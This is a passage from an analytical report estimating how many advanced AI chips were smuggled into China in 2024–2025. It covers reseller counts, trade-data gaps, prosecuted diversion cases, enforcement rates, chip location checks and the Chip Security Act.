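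### Counting chips as buyers resell them

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of resellers in China by the volume each one sells. The reseller count comes mainly from journalists. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell controlled chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

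Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 resellers each sold 204 to 12,000 smuggled chips in 2024. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 resellers and 1,565 chips per reseller, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such resellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000.

This is close to the CNAS figure of 140,000, as expected, because the ranges come from CNAS. It's only a rough reconstruction, because a few very large resellers can raise the total well above an estimate based on the typical one. The number of chips sold by resellers could be anywhere from fewer than 8,000, if every input were at its lowest value, to 1.8 million, if every input were at its highest.

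The Financial Times reported that resellers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, when the United States was restricting the H20. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled $400 million of these sales, so Epoch AI allows for much larger resellers in those months. It also widens its range for the number of resellers in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists were counting them.

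This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the diversion side. Epoch AI gives the diversion side more weight, yet its combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher figure. This is because each run of the simulation averages one result from each side, and both distributions have a long tail of very high values. One such value is enough to pull up the average.

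For example, suppose each method can give 1, 2 or 6 with equal probability. Each has a median of 2, but the nine possible averages are 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 3.5, 4, 4 and 6, which have a median of 3.5.

Averaging makes sense if the errors on the two sides tend to cancel out. Another approach is to treat the methods as rival accounts and pick one at random in each run. The combined median would then lie between 530,000 and 700,000, nearer the lower figure if the diversion side had more weight. The 90% range would be wider, with a lower end between 180,000 and 230,000 and an upper end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. The choice of approach changes the median only modestly, but averaging makes the published range look more precise than either method is alone.

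Epoch AI's total is higher than its predecessors' because it assumes both more chips and more powerful ones.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Over both years, Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher for the number of chips but 47% higher for computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, Nvidia's newest models at the time. A B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times investigation both support this assumption, so Epoch AI's capacity figure is probably the better one for 2025.

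### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Trade statistics provide a way to check for smuggling without assuming how much of it investigators detect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026).

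China recorded imports of servers that the exporting country did not record as exports. This is the reverse of the mismatch in Central Asia, where goods bound for Russia were recorded as leaving Europe but never arrived in Central Asia. Smuggling could produce this pattern, because reselling controlled chips is legal in China and importers there have little reason to lie to customs. The exporter has more to hide, especially since Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025.

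Two seizures in Malaysia show how servers can be missing from export figures. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers displayed 72 server units that had been declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, they stopped another shipment with a similar false description (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If the shipments had got through, Malaysia would have recorded the servers as exports of parts. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia, but neither report identifies the destination as China.

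There are also innocent explanations. Malaysia makes servers itself. Supermicro's factory in Johor can make up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has a plant there too, according to TrendForce (2025). If a Malaysian factory sells an ordinary server to a trader in Singapore, who resells it to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia, where the server was made. The same kind of difference in bookkeeping produced the gap between American and Mexican semiconductor figures.

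The two countries may also honestly classify the same equipment differently, one as a server and the other as parts. Freight costs and shipments that cross the new year could explain a small gap, but not a sixfold one. Some of the servers may also have been legal, since H20 servers needed no licence until April 2025. Prices per server would help distinguish between these explanations, because a server with eight advanced AI chips can cost more than $200,000, far more than an ordinary server.

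If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, with the same prices and chip mix as in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27% of Epoch AI's median. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If importers declared resale prices, the same sum would cover only 90,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents.

The Supermicro servers reportedly went to a company in Bangkok, so they may be largely separate from the Malaysian flow. Together the two flows would total 160,000 to 320,000 H100-equivalents if, as Epoch AI assumes, at least half of the Supermicro servers reached China. That total excludes other routes and is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's overall range. The Malaysian figures therefore make very low estimates less likely but can't confirm the median.

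C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found far less diversion in individual shipping records. In six months of records, it traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, whereas the Malaysian gap grew by about $800 million every six months on average. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it thinks its total almost certainly understates the diversion.

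### Smuggled chips as a share of the world's and China's

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled to China, or 3.3% of the world's stock of about 20 million. Its 90% range is 1.5% to 8% of that stock.

The dependence share is much higher. Epoch AI writes that the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in its list of allegations equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those two sources. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to 1.86 million, about 35% of it smuggled. The share would be 19% if 290,000 were smuggled and 57% if 1.6 million were.

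The Institute for Progress reports only 22%, mainly because it also counts computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Combining Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling with ChinaTalk's estimates for the other sources shows how much including rented capacity lowers the percentage.

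| Source of capacity, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of chips in China | Share including rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 45% | 30% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 23% | 15% |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 33% | 22% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | – | 34% |

The same 660,000 H100-equivalents make up a third of the chips in China and 22% of the capacity Chinese companies can use. With ChinaTalk's own lower estimate of smuggling, those shares fall to 25% and 16%. By the Institute's figures, smuggled chips are 22% of the total and rented chips are 24%, so smuggled chips make up 29% of the total excluding rentals (22/76).

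Rented capacity is the least certain part of the total. ChinaTalk gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million. Smuggled chips would make up 24% of the total in the table if rented capacity were 670,000, and 6% if it were 9 million. Some chips may also be counted twice. Megaspeed rented chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, so a server that Nvidia's audit missed could appear in one estimate as smuggled and in another as rented.

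Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the capacity China acquired in 2024 for training models, but only 6% of the capacity it acquired for running them. Much of the difference is due to the H20. China legally bought about 1.5 million of these chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their value for running models, because they have fast memory, which is important for that work.

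TSMC in Taiwan made some of the chips that Huawei sold, and the United States has investigated whether this broke its export controls. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's chips as domestic. Counting the TSMC-made ones as leakage would raise the share of chips that got around the controls, even though these were not smuggled Nvidia chips.

The smuggled share of Chinese companies' computing capacity may soon change even if smuggling doesn't. Under rules introduced in November 2026, data centres abroad need permission to rent a Chinese company more than the capacity of about 750 H100s, 정 reports. Existing providers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop. If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity and didn't replace it, their total capacity would fall by 24%, and the smuggled share in the Institute's estimate would rise from 22% to 29%.

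## How the chips got through and what enforcement caught

In the best-documented smuggling cases, a company that could lawfully buy AI chips ordered them, lied about who would use them, and sent them on to China. Harithas divides the route into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving the port, and transshipment. According to Grunewald, the buyer is usually a little-known company that orders far more chips than it has a clear use for.

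Some of the final customers are public institutions. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials.

In the three cases below, only the smallest has produced a guilty plea.

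| Case | What is at issue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company, at least $510 million of them allegedly sent on to China | Indictment, March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 136,000 chips imported, about 50,000 not found in Nvidia's first audit | Under investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips exported, or that it tried to export | Guilty plea, October 2025 |

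### Supermicro and the dummy servers

American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, and everything in it is an allegation.

Prosecutors allege that the men directed a front company in South-East Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro's own staff approved the orders on the basis of false records. Many of the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to the front company, which had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

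Prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, about a fifth of what the front company bought over two years. They clearly believe that more went in other months, but they give no amount.

The number of servers is also unclear. If the $2.5 billion bought 80,000 chips, eight to a server, each server cost about $250,000 on average, and $510 million would pay for roughly 2,000. An FBI official quoted in the same announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", but the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummies to stand in for the real ones, which fits the higher figure better.

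The servers' electricity needs provide a separate check. Grunewald reports that the buyer was a Bangkok company called OBON, and that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand's total data centre capacity is only a few hundred megawatts. An unknown company could hardly have run that many servers there without anyone noticing, although this doesn't show where they went.

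The dummies were non-working copies of Supermicro's servers. The defendants allegedly placed them in a rented warehouse for Supermicro's August 2025 audit and later reused some for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker and another man preparing for the second visit by using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. By the first audit, the $510 million of servers had allegedly been gone for about three months, so even a perfect inspection would have detected the diversion too late to intercept them.

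### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. American officials suspect that Megaspeed also shipped some chips to China, which the company categorically denies.

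In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia carried out the audit that left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them later said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the chips, and in November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one".

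If the later count is right, the main evidence of smuggling by Megaspeed largely disappears. But a count shows only where chips are on the day of the visit. If inspectors visit sites on different dates and don't check serial numbers, an owner can move hardware between sites and have it counted twice. According to The Cipher Brief, The Information reported a similar trick in December 2025, in which smugglers bought servers for data centres in South-East Asia, waited for inspectors to approve them, then took the centres apart and sent the servers to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen "no substantiation" of this.

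The governments involved have not worked together closely. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Singapore complained of "limited information or assistance" from the United States when it investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025. Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that neither Singapore nor the United States had formally asked for Malaysia's help. The Malaysian trade ministry denied that it had cleared Megaspeed's local subsidiary and said it was checking whether any of the chips had left the country.

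### Hao Global's guilty plea

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department. They admitted that between October 2024 and May 2025 they had knowingly exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments from China to Hsu and his company. The smugglers falsified shipping papers and, according to The Cipher Brief, removed Nvidia's labels from the chips.

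Arnold & Porter (2025) notes that two other businessmen in the investigation, who ran technology companies in Virginia and New York, had been arrested and charged but not convicted.

Authorities seized more than $50 million of hardware and cash, equal to about 31% of the $160 million in shipments. That percentage isn't an interception rate, because the seizures included cash and came from the whole network, while the $160 million leaves out what the other members shipped. The share of chips that customs officers stopped could be much lower.

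### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

For years Huang insisted there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. He repeated this in May 2025. The Supermicro indictment alleges that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers were on their way to China that same month.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow, in which the smuggler was "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

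When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public, he replied that he had not lied, because he had believed that Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips. He said Nvidia was investigating and still had no proof of diversion. But he also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after its inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look in some of the boxes. Nvidia therefore had serious doubts about one of its largest customers in the region only weeks after Huang's public denial.

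The general admission is credible because it goes against Nvidia's interests, but it contains no figures, so it doesn't help in choosing between a low and a high estimate of the total. Huang's assurances about Megaspeed are less credible. He had an affair with one of its executives, whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, and did not tell Nvidia's board. He denies giving her confidential information and says he doesn't believe she was a spy.

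### How much Malaysia intercepted

Malaysian customs made both of its 2026 seizures of AI servers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport.

| Date | Servers | Value | Average per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 72 | 52.9 million ringgit (about $12.9 million) | $179,000 |
| 15 October | 30 | 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million) | $407,000 |

The Straits Times reported the first seizure, and Fortune reported the second. The dollar value for June uses October's exchange rate. Each October server cost more than twice as much as a June server, so the October servers probably held newer chips. The two shipments were worth about $25 million together. If the indictment is right, the Supermicro network was sending about that much to China every day in the spring of 2025.

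The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures gives a rough idea of how much gets through. It averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. If all of it was smuggled AI servers and the flow continued at the same rate in 2026:

interception rate = seized ÷ (seized + arrived) = 25 ÷ (25 + 1,600) ≈ 1.5%

That is below the 2.5% rate that failed to deter drug pilots over Peru. But both numbers in the calculation are uncertain. Customs officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempts, including the one in June, and may have stopped all five. Much of the trade gap may also have an innocent explanation.

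| Assumption | Interception rate |
|---|---|
| Two shipments stopped, the whole gap was smuggling | 1.5% |
| Five shipments of average value stopped, the whole gap was smuggling | 3.8% |
| Two shipments stopped, a quarter of the gap was smuggling | 5.9% |
| Five shipments stopped, a quarter of the gap was smuggling | 13.6% |

The periods don't match either, since the trade gap covers 2024 and 2025 and the seizures came in June and October 2026. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026, and the flow may have changed a good deal by then. Malaysia began to require export permits in July 2025, the Supermicro arrests in March 2026 may have frightened off other smugglers, and some Chinese companies could buy H200s legally from early 2026. The seized servers may not have been going to China. Malaysia most likely stopped a few per cent of the flow, but the evidence is too thin to rule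 out a rate above 10%.

### Officers, fines and permits

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, posts officers abroad to check where controlled goods end up. It reportedly had 8 of these officers in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 by the end of 2027, if Congress funds them. More officers can visit more warehouses, but the dummy servers suggest that visits achieve little unless inspectors can tell real servers from fake ones.

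The main charge in the Supermicro case carries up to 20 years in prison, and Hsu faced up to 10. Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gain from the offence, which may be too small to deter a company that considers only money. Suppose a scheme earns G and the chance of punishment is p. If the company pays the maximum fine but keeps its earnings, its expected profit is G − 2pG, which is positive if p is below 50%. If the government also confiscates the earnings, the threshold falls to 33%. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, which is below both thresholds, and not every detected case ends in a conviction. A front company can also close before it pays. Prison is probably the stronger deterrent, at least for people whom American authorities can arrest. One of the three Supermicro defendants was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

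Malaysia requires a permit to export, transit or transship advanced AI chips of American origin, but no licence to import them. It also doesn't require data centres to say who uses their chips, though people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh. The government can therefore stop a shipment at the airport if it knows what the shipment contains, but it has no routine way of noticing when chips leave a data centre.

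### The American rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a company in Thailand or Malaysia could usually buy advanced AI chips without an American licence. A rule that took effect on 19 November now requires a licence to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

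The licence requirement lets officials review an order before the chips leave, so they no longer have to trace each server afterwards. They can check whether the destination country has enough data centre capacity for the order, much as the Allies compared neutral countries' imports with their normal consumption in the First World War. An order for 100 megawatts of servers from an obscure company in Bangkok would have been hard to justify.

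The exemption for American companies is a possible weak point, since Hao Global was based in Texas. Exporters have to report sales made under it, so the government will at least have a record. Smugglers can also move to other countries. The Straits Times has reported that Taiwan suspects smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to China through Japan, which is not one of the five.

A second part of the rule deals with remote access and applies worldwide. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of a chip's speed, or about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay below the limit by splitting a customer's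 chips between linked sites. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers.

The requirement applies only if the exporter knows how the chips will be used, which front companies are set up to hide. Under the rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit will "face future export restrictions" if they have no licence by the February 2027 deadline. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about whether past rentals were legal could be challenged. The Bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

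Closing the legal route could make smuggling more attractive. A Chinese company that can rent chips in Johor has less reason to pay a smuggler, and if it loses that access, it may be willing to pay more for chips inside China. This is a reason to expect more attempts to get around the physical controls in 2027.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could help prove its own location. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

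maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southernmost province. A chip that replies within 12 milliseconds is at most 1,800 kilometres from Singapore, so it can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, could reply much faster.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to the landmark but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. A reply after 30 milliseconds is compatible with any distance up to 4,500 kilometres, so the chip could be in China or in Malaysia on a slow connection. Near the Chinese border, the landmark has to be close to the chip, because each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance.

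Chips that are switched off don't reply. Huang told the Senate that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, so a missing reply is a reason to send an inspector rather than proof of smuggling. The method also fails if someone copies the secret key out of a chip, because another computer near the landmark could then answer in its place. It doesn't show who is using the chip either, so a server in Johor would pass every check while a company in Beijing rented it.

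Despite these limits, the check would probably have helped in two of the cases. Dummy servers have no key, so they can't reply. At Megaspeed, fast replies could have confirmed the location of any working chips without a dispute about which warehouses Nvidia had visited.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Huang described it to the Senate as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. Smugglers presumably won't run it if it is optional.

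The industry disagrees about whether compulsory checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could do the checks. Foster cosponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Measuring a reply time is not difficult in itself, but protecting the key and deciding what to do about chips that don't respond are harder.

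### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. It was not law as of 3 December 2026, although some accounts suggest otherwise. Kozlowskyj's summary in *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) says that Congress approved the bill on 26 March 2026, but he later explains that this meant sending it to the full House for a vote. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) confirms that only the House Foreign Affairs Committee acted that day.

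Sources also differ on how the committee voted. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while The Lobby News' bill record, *Chip Security Act*, lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The committee may have held both votes, since committees often approve a text by voice and then record the vote that sends it to the full House. Either way, the bill had support from both parties.

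Its best chance of becoming law now is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want to add to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The committee's version is weaker than many descriptions suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, so periodic audits would satisfy it without a signal from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random because periodic ones give smugglers time to prepare. The Supermicro allegations support this, because the defendants allegedly set up their dummies before the inspectors arrived.

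The timetable is also slow. The department would have a year to impose the first requirements, compared with 180 days in the original bill of May 2025. It would have until two years after enactment to study stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, another two years to do so. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027 and stronger ones until about the end of 2030. The requirements would apply when chips are exported or change hands abroad, so they would do little to locate chips already running in China.

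## What leakage rate is realistic for AI chips

The table sorts the leakage figures for each case by ratio. A blank means there is no usable figure or the ratio doesn't apply. Years to detection run from a network's first known deal or delivery to its exposure.

| Case | Per-attempt success | Volume leakage | Diverted share | Dependence share | Years to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confederacy, 1861–65 | about 80% (steamers) | 4% (cotton by steamer, 1864), 11% (cotton, all routes) | | | |
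| Germany, 1914–18 | | 39–59% (all imports) | | | |
| Blockade runners from Asia, 1941–44 | 86%, falling to 20% | | | small (rubber) | |
| Soviet bloc, 1970s and 1980s | | | | | 3–5 |
| Iraq, Libya and Iran | | | | nearly 100% (Libya), under 3% (Iran) | 6–15 |
| Russia's battlefield goods, 2023 | | 41–60% (quantity) | | | |
| AI chips, 2024–25 | 86–99% (Malaysia only, very rough) | | 3% of world stock (1.5–8%) | 35% (19–57%) | 1–3 |
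| Cocaine, 2023 | at least 39% (weight) | | | | |

Nobody knows how many AI chips China would have bought without the controls, so volume leakage can only be estimated roughly, by dividing the diverted share by the share of world capacity that China would otherwise have had. If China would have had a fifth of world capacity, smuggling 3% of the world's stock means volume leakage of 15%. If it would have had a tenth, volume leakage is 30%. Both results fall between the leakage rates for the Confederacy's cotton exports and Germany's imports in the First World War.

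The share of China's AI computing capacity that comes from smuggled chips is even less certain for a single year. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the model-training capacity China acquired in 2024.

### Which case AI chips resemble

No earlier case matches AI chips on every feature that affects leakage.

| Feature | AI chips | Closest earlier case | Effect on leakage |
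|---|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Five main designers | Specialised nuclear equipment | Lowers it |
| Value per kilogram | About $2,000 for a server | Soviet bloc's VAX computers | Raises it |
| Willing transit states | About ten plausible ones | Russia's electronics | Raises it |
| State backing for the buyer | Tolerance, with little sign of direction | Confederate blockade runners | Raises it somewhat |
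| Mark-up | 50–100% | Russia's electronics | Raises it |
| Traceability | Serial numbers, possibly location checks | None | Lowers it if governments use it |
| Need for service and power | Spare chips and a large power supply | Soviet bloc's computers | Lowers it a little |

Transport is hardly an obstacle to smuggling AI chips. Grunewald and Aird (2023) note in *AI chip smuggling into China* that an Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs 123 kilograms, and that an aircraft with the payload of an Airbus A380 could carry about 550 of them. The 280,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025 would fill about 64 such flights. By contrast, moving a normal year's cotton past the Union blockade would have taken more than 6,000 steamers.

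Smugglers can also choose among several routes. Grunewald and Aird named ten likely transit countries in 2023, and the American licence rule of November 2026 covers only four of them. The six it leaves out include India, Taiwan and the Philippines. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced diverted shipments for C4ADS and found that some went through India.

The Chinese government's role is harder to classify. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) attributed the trade more to independent entrepreneurs than to state-backed networks. China lets dealers resell the chips openly, but it has restricted imports of the H20. The Confederacy is a fair comparison, since private owners ran the ships for profit and the government wanted the cargo. A state that organised the smuggling itself, as Iraq did, could accept much heavier losses.

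Profits are high enough to attract new smugglers. Grunewald and Aird calculated that using a front company posing as a cloud provider would add only about 3% to the cost of each chip, and using a network of small shell companies would add about 25%. Epoch AI puts resale prices 50 to 100% above the manufacturer's price. Enforcement would have to raise smugglers' costs many times over to make smuggling unprofitable.

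The need for service is a weaker constraint on AI chips than it was on Soviet computers. One person who had helped place a large order told Grunewald and Aird that the only later contact with Nvidia was to replace broken chips. CNAS estimates that about 5% of A100s fail each year in heavy use, so the owner of 10,000 smuggled chips would need about 500 replacements a year. Power needs can expose a front company abroad, but they are no obstacle once the servers reach China.

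The best reason to expect AI chips to leak less than ordinary microchips have leaked to Russia is that few companies make them, but the United States made little use of this advantage in South-East Asia in 2024 and 2025.

### What drug seizures can and cannot show

The world produced 3,708 tons of cocaine in 2023 and authorities seized 2,275 tons, according to a summary of UN figures on ReliefWeb. That is an apparent interception rate of 61%, far above any estimate for AI servers.

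The true interception rate is probably lower. UNODC (2026), the UN's drugs and crime office, warns that seizure weights often include whatever traffickers have mixed with the drug, while production estimates refer to pure cocaine. If seized cocaine were 70% pure on average, the rate would be 43%. Production may also be higher than the UN thinks. According to Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction Estimate Accuracy*, the UN doubted its own estimates of cocaine production because it had calculated a 1998 interception rate of 46% for cocaine but only 17% for opiates.

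Large seizures haven't made cocaine scarce. Drug Policy Facts' *Estimated Worldwide Cocaine Seizures According to UNODC* shows that seizures rose closely in step with production from 2005 to 2020. The number of users grew from 17 million in 2013 to 25 million in 2023, and Zohar reports that production reached about 4,100 tons in 2024. Cocaine producers can replace seized drugs by making more, but chip smugglers can't make chips, so they can replace a lost shipment only by diverting another one from a legal buyer or a front company.

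Police forces have increasingly seized cocaine close to where it is made. South America's share of world seizures rose from 40% in 1998 to 64% in 2024, according to UNODC. The equivalent for AI chips is to check the buyer before the server leaves the factory.

Epoch AI prefers detection rates for corporate fraud (33%) and tax evasion (25%) to drug seizure rates because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. This is sensible because seizure rates measure interception, while chip smugglers leave a paper trail with the legal companies they buy from.

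But a tax office can demand the accounts of anyone in its country, while American investigators need foreign help to see those of a front company in Bangkok. That is a reason to think the true rate is below 25%, although very large schemes may be easier to find.

The estimate changes only modestly depending on whether the detection rate comes from fraud or tax evasion. With the discounted tally of 192,000 H100-equivalents and 80% accuracy, a 33% detection rate implies a total of about 465,000, and a 25% rate implies about 614,000. Detection rates for drugs would give totals from about 250,000 (at 61%) to 900,000 (at 17%).

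### How the 2023 forecast turned out

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird forecast that smugglers could bring about 5,500 advanced AI chips into China in 2025, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. They assumed that people linked to China would try to smuggle chips on a large scale and that the United States would take no new measures to stop them. CNAS repeated the upper bound as about 4% of world output, which it called the most optimistic case for smugglers. That percentage was based on the assumption that Nvidia would make 5 million leading chips in 2025.

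By number of chips, leakage probably exceeded the forecast's upper bound. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 50 times the forecast's central figure, and ChinaTalk's is 216,000.

The 4% figure, the forecasters' best case for smugglers, was more accurate. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and sales of computing capacity had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 2025 accounts for 60% of all capacity ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), or about 12 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate of 480,000 smuggled in 2025 is 4% of that year's sales, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 10.7%.

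The forecast's assumption about losses in transit has held up well. Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to lose about 2% of their chips on the way, with a range of 0.1 to 12%, and the rough interception rates for Malaysia are 1.5 to 13.6%. They went wrong on the size of orders. In their larger scenario, two front companies each buy 8,000 chips a year and divert 80% of them:

2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips

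The front company in the Supermicro case allegedly bought about 40,000 chips a year, although front companies had been expected to avoid orders big enough to make the news. Megaspeed imported nearly 50,000 a year, and even if it smuggled none of them, its purchases show that an obscure company could get that many.

This test is imperfect because the outcome is itself an estimate. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate for 2024, which the later models drew on, so the forecast and the outcome are not fully independent.

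### Why repeated shipments should expose a network

An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that a smuggling scheme run through a cloud company could go unnoticed for years. This seems difficult over many shipments. If each shipment has an independent 5% chance of exposing the network, the network has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of surviving 50 shipments, and investigators detect it on the 20th shipment on average.

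Smugglers can improve their odds by sending fewer, larger shipments. The table shows how many shipments it would take to move $510 million of servers, the amount that allegedly reached China over a few weeks in the Supermicro case.

| Average shipment | Shipments needed | Chance that none is detected, at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| $268,000 (average of the 50 that Kondi traced) | about 1,900 | practically zero |
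| $12.5 million (average of Malaysia's two seizures) | 41 | 12% |
| $125 million (a planeload of 550 servers) | 4 | 81% |

A planeload of servers may attract more attention than a single crate. But even if the risk of detection were 20% per planeload, the chance of every planeload escaping detection would be 41%, far higher than with small shipments.

Networks also differ in skill. Suppose half run a 1% risk per shipment and half run a 9% risk. The average is still 5%, but about 31% of networks now survive 50 shipments, nearly all of them from the lower-risk half. Those networks would go on to move most of the goods.

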